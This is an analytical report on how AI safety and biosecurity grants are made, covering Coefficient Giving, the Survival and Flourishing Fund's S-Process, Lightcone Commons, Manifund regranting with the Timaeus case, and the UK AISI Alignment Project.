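Coefficient has acted on one possible conflict of interest. Some of the safety work it wants to support takes place in companies, and investing in them could give it shares whose value depends on the policies it funds people to influence. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would immediately give such shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. According to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from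 its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), this is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, although the foundation will not receive any cash for some time.

The policy removes a direct financial interest in the companies Coefficient invests in, but it does not cover any AI shares Moskovitz may own personally. Coefficient has also supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, so the donated shares might eventually replace grants Good Ventures would otherwise have made. Good Ventures would then still benefit indirectly when the companies did well.

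## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons: grants by a panel of evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits a panel of part-time evaluators for each grant round and uses software to combine their opinions, whereas Coefficient Giving relies on permanent staff to judge applicants. The fund started in 2019 and had organised about $216 million of giving by November 2026, most of it from Jaan Tallinn. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a company of about ten people, runs the rounds, and donors supply the money for each one. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, adapts the panel method for more donors.

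### How the S-Process works

The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". A round goes as follows:

1. A group applies, and its application goes first to the fund's Speculators, about 40 people with budgets for fast grants. If one of them approves a Speculation Grant, the group is guaranteed a place in the next round.
2. The evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, skim all the eligible applications and investigate some of them. For each applicant they assess, they state how much good the first dollar would do and how fast the value of further dollars would fall.
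3. The evaluators meet several times to discuss their disagreements. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains, they vote on which topics to discuss, and can change their figures until the end of the last meeting.
4. The funder states, in the same way, how much each further dollar is worth when a given evaluator directs it.
5. The software simulates the evaluators spending the funder's money and adds up what each applicant receives. The funder can then adjust the final amounts.

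In the 2021 version, the simulated evaluators took turns giving away $1,000 until the money ran out. On each turn, the evaluator chose the applicant where they thought another $1,000 would be most valuable. An applicant therefore needs one enthusiastic evaluator more than it needs general approval.

For example, suppose a funder has $1 million and trusts two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, with half each. A theory group, a policy group and a newsletter have applied, and each could use up to $700,000. Ruth thinks highly of the theory group and sees no value in the policy group, while Omar thinks the reverse. Both find the newsletter acceptable. The table shows how they score the first dollar to each applicant. The value of further dollars falls in a straight line to zero at $700,000.

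| Applicant | Ruth's score | Omar's score | Average score | Grant under the S-Process | Grant if the software used average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10 | 0 | 5 | $400,000 | $312,000 |
| Policy group | 0 | 10 | 5 | $400,000 | $312,000 |
| Newsletter | 6 | 6 | 6 | $200,000 | $376,000 |

Ruth funds only the theory group until it has $280,000. The group's next dollar is then worth 6 to her, the same as the newsletter's first dollar, so she starts dividing her money between the two. Omar does the same with the policy group and the newsletter. Each ends up giving $400,000 to a favourite and $100,000 to the newsletter. The newsletter gets $200,000 in total, half as much as either of the others, even though it has the highest average score and is the only applicant that both would support.

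How much the funder trusts each evaluator also affects the grants. If the funder gave Ruth $700,000 to direct and Omar $300,000, the policy group's grant would fall to about $300,000, and the newsletter's would rise above $260,000 because Ruth would have money left after funding her favourite.

A funder who wants to give consensus more weight can send some of the money through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that uses the average of all the real evaluators' curves, as in the last column of the table. It directed 10% of the money in 2025 and 16% in 2026.

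Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who evaluated applications in late 2021, noticed that the method rewarded groups for asking for more. If the newsletter convinced both evaluators that it could use $1.4 million instead of $700,000, its grant would rise from $200,000 to $275,000, although its first dollar would do no more good than before. Evaluators could correct for this only partly, by changing the shape of the curve. The fund was then planning to allow any downward-sloping curve, which would make it easier for evaluators to show that a group needs only $200,000. But they would still have to judge whether a group was exaggerating.

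### Speculation Grants and matching pledges

An S-Process round takes six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Speculation Grants give applicants some money in the meantime. These grants are made by Speculators, who each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Most recipients get their money within a month of approval, and the next round pays money back into the Speculators' budgets. Their combined budget is now about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started.

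Speculators also control entry to the main round. Over 95% of the applications past panels evaluated had received a Speculation Grant. Evaluators can add an application without one but rarely do. The support of one Speculator is enough, just as the support of one evaluator is enough on the panel. Some Speculators are anonymous, so a newcomer can't always find out who they are.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that Speculators had already paid out $6.15 million of the money the panel later recommended. Speculators sometimes gave a group more than the panel recommended. The Secure AI Project, for example, received $520,000 from Speculators, but the panel recommended $383,000. The fund counts such differences, which total $590,000, as extra spending on the round.

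In 2025 the fund also began offering some grants as matching pledges, at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars for each dollar from other donors, up to a limit. Applicants can choose to take some or all of their money this way. The software favours those who do, because it counts the outside money they would need to raise to claim the pledge. The fund hopes this will bring in other donors and make groups less dependent on its own rounds.

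Pledges made up $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, or 28%. At least 29 of the 88 grants included one. For some groups the pledge was nearly the whole grant. PIBBSS, a research organisation, received $994,000 of its $1,014,000 this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had hundreds of past donors to ask, claimed its full match of $1.6 million. But if a three-person group had a pledge to match donations one to one up to $300,000, and raised only $120,000, it would end up with $240,000. With an ordinary grant of $200,000 instead, it would have $320,000. Asking for a pledge therefore makes sense for a small group only if it already knows who might give the donations to be matched.

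### The 2025 round

The fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in its 2025 round, well above its estimate of $10–20 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) puts the share for AI at about 86% and for biosecurity at 7%. The largest grant, just over $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Ashgro was the fiscal sponsor for eight of the 88 grants, one of them jointly.

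Twelve evaluators worked in three panels, which the fund calls tracks, with six on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track covers ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track covers ways to use AI to help people with little power. But every evaluator could recommend money for eligible applicants outside their own track, and many did. The Freedom Track's three evaluators directed $13.99 million, while applicants who had flagged their work for that track alone received $1.11 million. The track totals therefore show whose recommendations the funder followed, but reveal little about what the money paid for.

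Thirty of the 88 grants came entirely from one track, with seventeen from the Freedom Track, ten from the Main Track and three from the Fairness Track. PIBBSS also received nearly all its money from one track, with $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track. The other evaluators did not necessarily dislike these groups. Under the S-Process, the keenest evaluator funds a group first, and after that the others may see too little value in giving it another dollar. FAR.AI had broad but moderate support. It received no more than $170,000 from any track, but another $676,000 based on the average of everyone's scores.

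### The 2026 round

Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder for the 2026 main round. Manifund reports 115 recommended grants totalling $63.13 million, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Tallinn's share is almost the same as the total for the 2025 round, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share alone exceeded the fund's estimate of $14–28 million, which was made when he was the only funder.

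| Who directed the money | Evaluators | 2025 estimate ($m) | 2025 result ($m) | 2026 estimate ($m) | 2026 result ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean | – | – | 3.58 | – | 10.40 |
| **Total** | **12** | **10–20** | **34.33** | **14–28** | **63.13** |

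The 2025 results add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding.

Evaluators on the Freedom Track directed almost eight times the top of the track's estimate, averaging $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million on the Main Track. In the late 2021 round, the most trusted evaluator directed only about twice as much as the least trusted. A panel of twelve protects less against one person's mistakes when three members direct half the money, although the funders chose to trust those three and could adjust the final amounts.

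The round also led to disputes. On 9 September Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, wrote that its process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators recommended. It says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

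That year SFC set up an advisory panel of nine outside organisations to comment on grants whose likely benefits and harms were in dispute. It asked them to give a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 proposals, or to abstain. SFC says the panel has no power over decisions, and that earlier messages from SFC wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants. Four of the nine are publicly named: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation, and CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The first three received grants in the 2025 round, so some groups may be commenting on competitors for the same money.

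On 3 October the fund withdrew its recommendation of $258,000 in the 2025 round for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. It said that after the results came out it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders will not pay the rest.

If one evaluator's enthusiasm can secure a grant, the process will sometimes select work that other people consider harmful, and someone has to decide whether their objections count. In 2026 SFC made some of those decisions itself after the evaluators had finished, so a recommendation does not guarantee an applicant a grant. The fund's published total fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the announcement.

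### Why donors wait for one another

Lightcone Commons points out that charitable donors, unlike investors, have an incentive to let others give first. Investors want to be first to fund a promising company because early money buys the most shares. But if two donors both want a project to exist, the one who lets the other pay can spend their own money on something only they care about. If both wait, a small group can run out of money even though both donors would gladly have kept it going.

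A matching pledge discourages donors from holding back, since a donor who stays out also forfeits the match. But someone still has to make the pledge, and the group has to do the fundraising. Lightcone Commons tries to settle each funder's share in advance. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round, so neither pays less by waiting for the other to commit. If one is giving $10 million and the other $5 million, they share a $300,000 grant as $200,000 and $100,000.

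If the smaller funder wanted the project to have only $150,000, the larger funder would pay $100,000 of that amount and the smaller funder $50,000. The larger funder would then pay the remaining $150,000 alone, bringing its total to $250,000.

The rule works only if funders are honest about what they want. A funder who leaves a popular project off their list pays nothing towards it, and the other funder covers the full cost. Funders can see one another's priorities, which makes this easier to notice but also easier to plan. They can also change their choices in response to one another, and a round ends only when all of them approve the result. Another weakness is that shares depend on how much a funder gives in the round, not on wealth. A billionaire who puts in $1 million pays the same share of a joint grant as someone for whom $1 million is a large sacrifice. Lightcone Commons describes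 the rule as good enough, not perfect.

### How Lightcone Commons works

Oliver Habryka launched the platform through Lightcone Infrastructure, which had helped develop the S-Process software. His launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, invites anyone who gives away more than $100,000 a year. Funders can read the applications and most of the evaluations before committing any money, and can leave until they lock in their final amounts. They then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who misses the deadline from future rounds.

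The basic method is the same as the S-Process. Evaluators rank how they would spend money on projects, and funders rank evaluators, projects or both. Funders pay fees of 5% on top of their grants, with 3% of the grant amount going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators who directed the money. A $300,000 grant costs its funders $315,000. Lightcone lowers the fees for people who give large amounts.

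Habryka dropped several features of the older process. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant, and the software gives matching pledges no special boost. There are no tracks, and evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise or recommend groups that never applied. Funders can also give budgets to "direct grantors", who pay for urgent work between rounds. Lightcone refills those budgets from the next round's grants to the same projects.

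No evaluator or funder on the platform can block another's grant, though Lightcone may refuse to process a payment itself. This avoids the late interventions of SFC's 2026 round, but leaves each funder to decide which allegations about an applicant to believe. In November, Nathan Young, one of the platform's evaluators, wondered in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026) whether the field was back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022". He wanted a way for people to report bad conduct but could not see how to keep it from discouraging open discussion. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested an "AI safety court" whose findings different organisations could use.

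| | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Tallinn and Moskovitz | Tallinn, Moskovitz and at least four others in the first round |
| Entry | A Speculation Grant in nearly all cases | Open to any applicant |
| Individuals | Must already have a fiscal sponsor | Lightcone sponsors them if the work is charitable |
| Reading | Every evaluator at least skims each eligible application | Evaluators choose what to read |
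| Deadline to results | Over five months | About two months planned for the first round |
| Frequency | Yearly | Quarterly at launch; now aiming for monthly |

Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* asks only what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, plus some practical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting. Other funds can also collect applications through the platform. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applicants to that Ought-sponsored fund also enter the general round automatically.

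### The first Lightcone round

At launch, Habryka expected the first round to give away $15–25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund each contributed about $2 million. More money then arrived, and by 12 October Young expected the round to advise on about $50 million. By 1 November the figure on the site was about $45 million.

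Applications closed on 23 August. In November Lightcone announced that it had decided the grants and published a report on the round. Manifold Markets, the forecasting site, said the funders had collectively granted it $275,000. If the final total is close to $45 million, the round gave away more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund did in all of 2025, after about two months of evaluation instead of five. The round had 15 confirmed evaluators, including Mowshowitz, Habryka, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

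The 2% fee would give those evaluators up to $900,000 in total, or $60,000 each on average. This is good pay for what Habryka expects to be at least 60 to 80 hours of work for a new evaluator in the first round. But each evaluator's pay depends on how much money funders send through them, so it rewards being persuasive as well as being right. Publishing the evaluators' choices would let funders check later whether an evaluator's favourites had succeeded and decide whether to trust that person again.

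### What an evaluator saw in 2021

Mowshowitz took part in the round that distributed $9.6 million in late 2021. The work included four meetings lasting hours, private discussions, calls with applicants and a lot of reading. He felt the work took a great deal of time, but far less than such a sum deserved.

The evaluators had more money than good places to put it. Mowshowitz thought any one of them, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each found good uses that the others had missed or valued less. This is the best evidence that a mixed panel broadens what gets funded. It also means that a group could get funded without being outstanding, as long as it convinced one evaluator that funding it was better than leaving the money unspent.

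The panel was less varied than it could have been. Most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund has no formal link to the movement. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of effective altruism, thought that reputations and friendships had strongly influenced the decisions. He advised applicants to have a familiar story about how their work would help, to get to know insiders without creating a conflict of interest, and to avoid anything that might make people uncomfortable. He thought this was what worked, but not how grants should be decided. Several evaluators with similar tastes can miss an unusual project as easily as one grantmaker can, however the software processes their scores.

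He also worried that the process pushed groups to grow. A group that could describe a use for a large sum got more, and then felt pressure to spend it so that it could ask for the same amount next time. The evaluators told a few recipients that they didn't need to hurry to spend their grants.

Mowshowitz has kept taking part despite these doubts. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he says he has done four rounds with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and calls the new platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea.

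### What small groups can expect

A small group with an unusual idea has a better chance with twelve judges than with one, since it needs to win over only one or two of them. Planning around the result is harder, because the fund held two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 but has since held only one main round a year, apart from special rounds on particular topics. Half of the 2025 grants were worth less than about $240,000, which would last a team of three researchers spending $32,100 a month in total about seven and a half months. Many groups therefore need another funder before the next round, even if they win a grant every time. If the next round follows the same calendar, a group that missed the deadline of 22 April 2026 might get no answer from a panel until autumn 2027.

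The size of each round is also hard to predict. The table combines the 2026 figures with those in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and leaves out a special 2024 round on hardware.

| Round | Fund's estimate ($m) | Amount distributed or due ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, second half | 8–12 | 9.6 |
| 2022, first half | 5–10 | 8.1 |
| 2022, second half | 8 | 10.0 |
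| 2023, first half | 10 | 21.0 |
| 2023, second half | 9–21 | 21.3 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.9 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.9 |
| 2026 | 14–28 | 63.6 |

Every round since late 2022 has exceeded its estimate, which has benefited applicants as a whole. But the unpredictable totals make it hard for a group to judge how much to ask for, and a larger total doesn't guarantee any particular group a larger grant. The evaluators also change from round to round, so a group can lose its main supporter without doing anything wrong.

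Conflicts of interest are common because the people best placed to judge AI safety groups often run one. In the 2021 round, evaluators declared their conflicts and the panel voted on them. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about a group but could not fund it or otherwise join the discussion. In 2025 Nate Soares sat on the Main Track while leading the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the Freedom Track. This is consistent with the rule working, since other people chose the grant. But Mowshowitz found that excluding an evaluator mattered less than one might expect, because a colleague could fund the group instead. Outsiders also cannot check the interests of anonymous evaluators. There were three in 2025 and two in 2026.

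Lightcone's evaluators have similar ties. Habryka chooses most of them, is one himself, and runs the organisation that receives the platform's fees. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) advises donors about the platform and includes an appeal by Balsa Research, a policy non-profit that Mowshowitz helps to raise money for. Balsa wanted $650,000 to grow over the following year. Disclosing these interests helps donors allow for them, but a group with no friends among the evaluators may still be at a disadvantage.

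Unsuccessful applicants learn little about why they failed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks evaluators to give some feedback to the groups they assess, but an evaluator may only have skimmed an application. The fund's published results list only the groups that succeeded and show how much money came from each track, but give no reasons. Even detailed advice might not help an applicant who faces a new panel a year later. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators often write explanations for funders and may publish their rankings, but they do not have to reply to applicants. More frequent rounds would at least let a rejected group try again within weeks. Lightcone planned to close its second round in mid-December 2026, and Habryka hopes to reach an average decision time of two to three weeks early in 2027.

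## Manifund and Timaeus: small grants by individuals with their own budgets

On Manifund, one enthusiastic person with a budget can fund a group within days. One enthusiastic evaluator on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel can also get a group funded, but the group may wait months for an answer. Austin Chen founded Manifund in 2023, a year after the FTX Future Fund tried this model, known as regranting, on a far larger scale.

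### How a regrant happens

Applicants post proposals on Manifund's public website, where anyone can comment or donate. A regrantor who likes a proposal can fund it alone, and explains the decision publicly. Manifund says the money can reach the recipient's bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant. Regrantors can also approach people who have not applied and immediately promise them money.

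Manifund looks for regrantors who have a record of backing good projects early and, ideally, at least five hours a month to spare. It mostly avoids professional grantmakers, since they can already direct money elsewhere. In 2025 it made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy, partly because Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000.

In 2025, 144 projects on the site received about $5.9 million. In the first ten months of 2026, about 167 projects received $7.05 million. The average was a little over $40,000 in both years. Regranting is only part of this. In 2025, the 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sent another $1.75 million through the site. For 2026, Manifund (2026) hoped to raise $5 million for regranting, enough to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, with some left over.

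### Timaeus, from $143,200 to $160 million

In mid-2023 a team of four wanted to spend six months testing an idea called developmental interpretability. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained AI model. This team wanted to study how a model's internal structure forms during training, and suspected that much of it forms in sudden jumps, known as phase transitions. They planned to look for these jumps in several models and compare them with structures that other researchers had already found. They also planned to assess privately whether the method might help make AI more powerful. They had no other funding yet, but had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another funder, Lightspeed.

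That August four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, gave the team a total of $143,200. Hubinger, the main funder, had mentored one of the team, Jesse Hoogland, in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In a review for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) considers this regranting at its best, because donors may know that Hubinger is an expert but lack his knowledge of the people he has worked with.

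The team launched as Timaeus in October 2023, just after hiring its first research assistants. Later that autumn it received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

A second appeal on Manifund went much less well. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* sought money to extend Timaeus' runway from six months to about a year. According to Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, it asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, or 12%. Timaeus had proposed four research projects. It dropped one, and for another it never built the planned tool for detecting hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Work on the other two contributed to published papers, one of which the UK AI Security Institute funded. That institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the rest of the runway.

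Coefficient gave Timaeus larger grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was joining researchers from the UK AI Security Institute in a new non-profit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus, including three from its original team of four.

Coefficient's $160 million followed in July, six weeks after the first conversation about it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient is its only funder for now. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, so it will soon be too large to count as small. It acknowledges that it may hinder newer groups by competing with them for the few experienced researchers who could found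 one.

### What a 53-fold return measures

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant. That share, $32 million, is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. If the regrantors' $143,200 had grown by the same multiple, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting since it began.

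The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Growth since 2023 | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's: Timaeus earned 20% of the $160m | 53 times | $7.6m |
| Timaeus earned 50% of the $160m | 133 times | $19.1m |
| Timaeus earned 20% of the $108m base only | 36 times | $5.16m |
| Timaeus earned 10% of the $160m | 27 times | $3.8m |
| As Manifund's, with dilution | 27 times | $3.9m |

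The last row assumes that donors in 2024, 2025 and 2026 each "bought" a fifth of the organisation, reducing earlier donors' shares as new investors in a startup do. In the last three rows, the regrant to Timaeus is no longer enough to justify the cost of the whole programme, though it still looks like a very good investment.

The 20% is a guess. Manifund noted that about half of the founding team came from Timaeus, but chose a lower figure in case Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK institute, deserved much of the credit. Coefficient Giving described its grant as support for "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving".

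Even an accurate multiple would only measure how much money followed the first grant. A startup's investors can sell their shares, but Resolution has yet to turn the $160 million into research, and it describes its research directions as bets that could all fail.

Timaeus would probably have found money without Manifund. Richardson thinks so but isn't certain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already had the team's application, and within a few months it gave Timaeus three times as much as the regrantors had. Hoogland says the regrants let the team start months earlier. He is also fairly sure that they helped it win later grants, because other funders could see who had backed the work and why. If so, the regrantors gave Timaeus a head start and some credibility. That could easily be worth $143,200, but crediting them with a share of everything that followed assumes that Timaeus would have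 achieved nothing without them.

Chen's own recollection makes that unlikely. He remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus, in which everyone thought it was obviously good but nobody was sure whose budget the money should come from. With so many potential backers, one would probably have paid eventually.

### Six successes out of $5.2 million

Manifund has published a list of its best regrants, which it chose partly by asking the AI model Claude to rank them all.

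| Recipient | Regrants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Grew from 8 people to about 40 and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models | $190,000 | Became the standard test in research on making models forget such knowledge |
| Timaeus | $143,200 | Merged into Resolution |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 | Went from part-time staff to five full-time |
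| Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia | $27,500 | Built widely used tools for studying the inside of models |
| Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
| **Total** | **$740,900** | |

Long's grant is the best argument for regranting. It let him spend five weeks doing research instead of applying for jobs, and few institutions would process a grant that small. Apollo's grant, which makes up almost half of the money in the table, is the weakest argument, because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

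The six successes account for 14% of all the money Manifund has spent on regranting. Much less is known about the rest, and neither the list nor Richardson's review names a grant that led nowhere. Richardson does discuss three regrants, worth $550,000 in total, that seemed a poor fit for the programme:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Epoch AI $200,000 for a test of advanced AI models. Epoch kept the details confidential, and Richardson worried that the test might help companies make AI more capable.
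- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group whose leaders seemed inexperienced for the pace at which it was growing.

None of these had failed, and Chen added that Manifund was not calling them bad grants. Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research, for which two regrantors gave $9,000, was a milder disappointment. It drew about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous year's edition, and Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors, was less convinced than Richardson that the grant had been especially good.

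A few outstanding successes can't show whether a portfolio like this is good, because a mediocre one would probably have some too. Suppose two funders make 100 grants each, and one picks projects with a 2% chance of outstanding success while the other picks projects with a 4% chance. The weaker funder still has an 87% chance of at least one outstanding success, compared with 98% for the stronger, and about a 27% chance of having at least as many as the stronger. A list of failures wouldn't show whether the portfolio is good either, since about 96 of the stronger funder's grants would fall short of outstanding success.

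A fairer test would grade every grant by a standard fixed in advance and, as with the Long-Term Future Fund, follow up rejected applicants too. Manifund has made grading every grant easier by putting all its regrants on a public dashboard. The blog Astral Codex Ten goes further by reporting on the failures as well as the successes of its own small grants. Its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* shows that grading is still hard. One grantee proposed a new voting method for Seattle and lost, but a rival proposal that opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed and gave the city a different new method. The update leaves open whether that counts as a success.

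### What 581 applications cost

Manifund also hosted the 2026 grantmaking.ai round, an open competition that funded 33 of 581 applications, or about one in 18. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports a similar success rate, with 42 grants from 654 applications. The donor Anton Makiievskyi gave the $1 million for the grantmaking.ai round, which offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The organisers screened out 143 applications. Three reviewers, Leech, Kidd and Abramovitch, aimed to decide by 28 July, about two weeks after the priority review deadline.

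The time the 581 applicants spent depends on what counts as applying. BlueDot Impact's forms take less than an hour to fill in, but an applicant also has to plan a project and work out a budget. At the high end, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker once defended the organisation's form for small projects by saying Leech could have finished it in well under two days. The table values applicants' time at $50 an hour.

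| Hours per application | Total hours | Cost | Share of the $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,162 | $58,100 | 6% |
| 8 | 4,648 | $232,400 | 23% |
| 16 | 9,296 | $464,800 | 46% |

If each applicant spent eight hours, the applications took about two and a half years of full-time work in total, and people who received nothing did 94% of it. That is roughly $7,000 of applicants' time for each grant of about $30,300. The three reviewers would have needed much less time, about 330 hours in total, if each had spent 15 minutes on every application that passed the screening.

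Applying still made sense for the average applicant. A 1 in 18 chance of winning $30,300 is worth about $1,700, or $215 an hour for a day's work. Someone with a 1% chance could expect only $38 an hour, and newcomers have little way of knowing their own odds. Applicants could also reuse answers they had written for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Lightcone Commons imports applications from both grantmaking.ai and Manifund.

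The organisers had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on 14 August, they said they had "many ideas for the future" but would need time to finalise their plans. By 1 November they had not announced a second round.

Regranting takes far less of everyone's time when regrantors find the recipients themselves. If the 13 regrantors in 2025 each worked five hours a month, they would have worked 780 hours over the year. They gave away twice as much money as grantmaking.ai did. They save time largely by not considering most of the people who want money.

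### Who gets noticed

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible when regrantors back people others have missed or cannot fund. ChinaTalk was running on $35,000 a year because philanthropists were nervous about anything to do with China, and SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money. The argument is weaker for large grants to well-known groups. Chen noticed that Richardson's three poor fits all came from a single very busy regrantor giving at least $100,000 to an organisation that already had plenty of money.

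It can be hard to tell local knowledge from favouritism. Hubinger knew Hoogland's work because he had mentored him, and by October 2023 Hubinger was also an adviser to Timaeus. Hendrycks objected to Richardson's criticism and pointed to his earlier grant for WMDP, which was similar but had had more time to show results. That grant is now among Manifund's six successes, so a personal connection does not mean the money was wasted. But as Richardson observes, donors who want to support Hendrycks's organisation can give to it directly.

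A decision by one person is also checked less. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* describes a $5,000 gift to a group that runs hackathons, which the regrantor Renan Araujo matched. The published reasons were based largely on experience of running one of the group's hackathons, and included a suggestion that someone more technical judge the results. That is reasonable for $5,000, but Epoch received $200,000 based on a proposal that gave the public very little information. When Manifund launched its regranting programme in 2023, one reader suggested employing someone full-time to gather information about applicants for all the regrantors to use.

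A regrantor working alone may also fund something that better-informed funders have turned down for good reason. Manifund's *Announcing Manival* introduced a tool for assessing applicants, and one commenter proposed using it to flag groups that Open Philanthropy had once funded but no longer would. The same commenter thought a lack of great projects was a bigger problem.

Applicants who don't know a regrantor have a harder time, because a proposal on the site may never reach anyone with a budget, and Manifund asks people not to post requests for money on regrantors' profiles. Its staff acknowledge that regrantors are less active than they would like. They also say that many of the grants go out in the last months of the year, so someone who applies in spring may run out of savings while waiting.

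The grantmaking.ai round gave strangers a better chance of having their applications read, but the reviewers came from the same circle as before. All three had been Manifund regrantors, and Leech had received a regrant himself. They could also see one another's scores, so the first opinion may have influenced the others. To give outsiders a say, the organisers set aside $100,000 and planned to let the people who wrote the best public comments on applications decide who received it.

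## The Alignment Project: money from governments and AI companies

The Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million (about $36 million) for research on AI alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025. Applicants went through two stages of review, whereas a Manifund regrantor can decide alone and get money to a recipient within a week. The Alignment Project normally pays recipients each month for work they have already done.

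UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. The fund began with about £15 million and gained another £12 million in February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the fund offers £5 million of AWS computing credits, but UK AISI's published total does not separate cash from credits.

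### How the fund chose 60 projects

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *How to apply* invites universities, non-profits, start-ups and independent teams, and expects most projects to last 6 to 24 months. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organisation, so most doctoral students could not lead a project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says the institute would consider finding hosts for teams of one or two people, but warns that people with no record of successful work in the field were less likely to get a grant. For-profit companies could receive investment in return for shares.

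The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries by its deadline of 10 September 2025. UK AISI had allowed a week to choose a shortlist. It judged each short expression of interest on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and an application had to pass on all five. The S-Process works in nearly the opposite way, since one evaluator's enthusiasm can outweigh the others' doubts.

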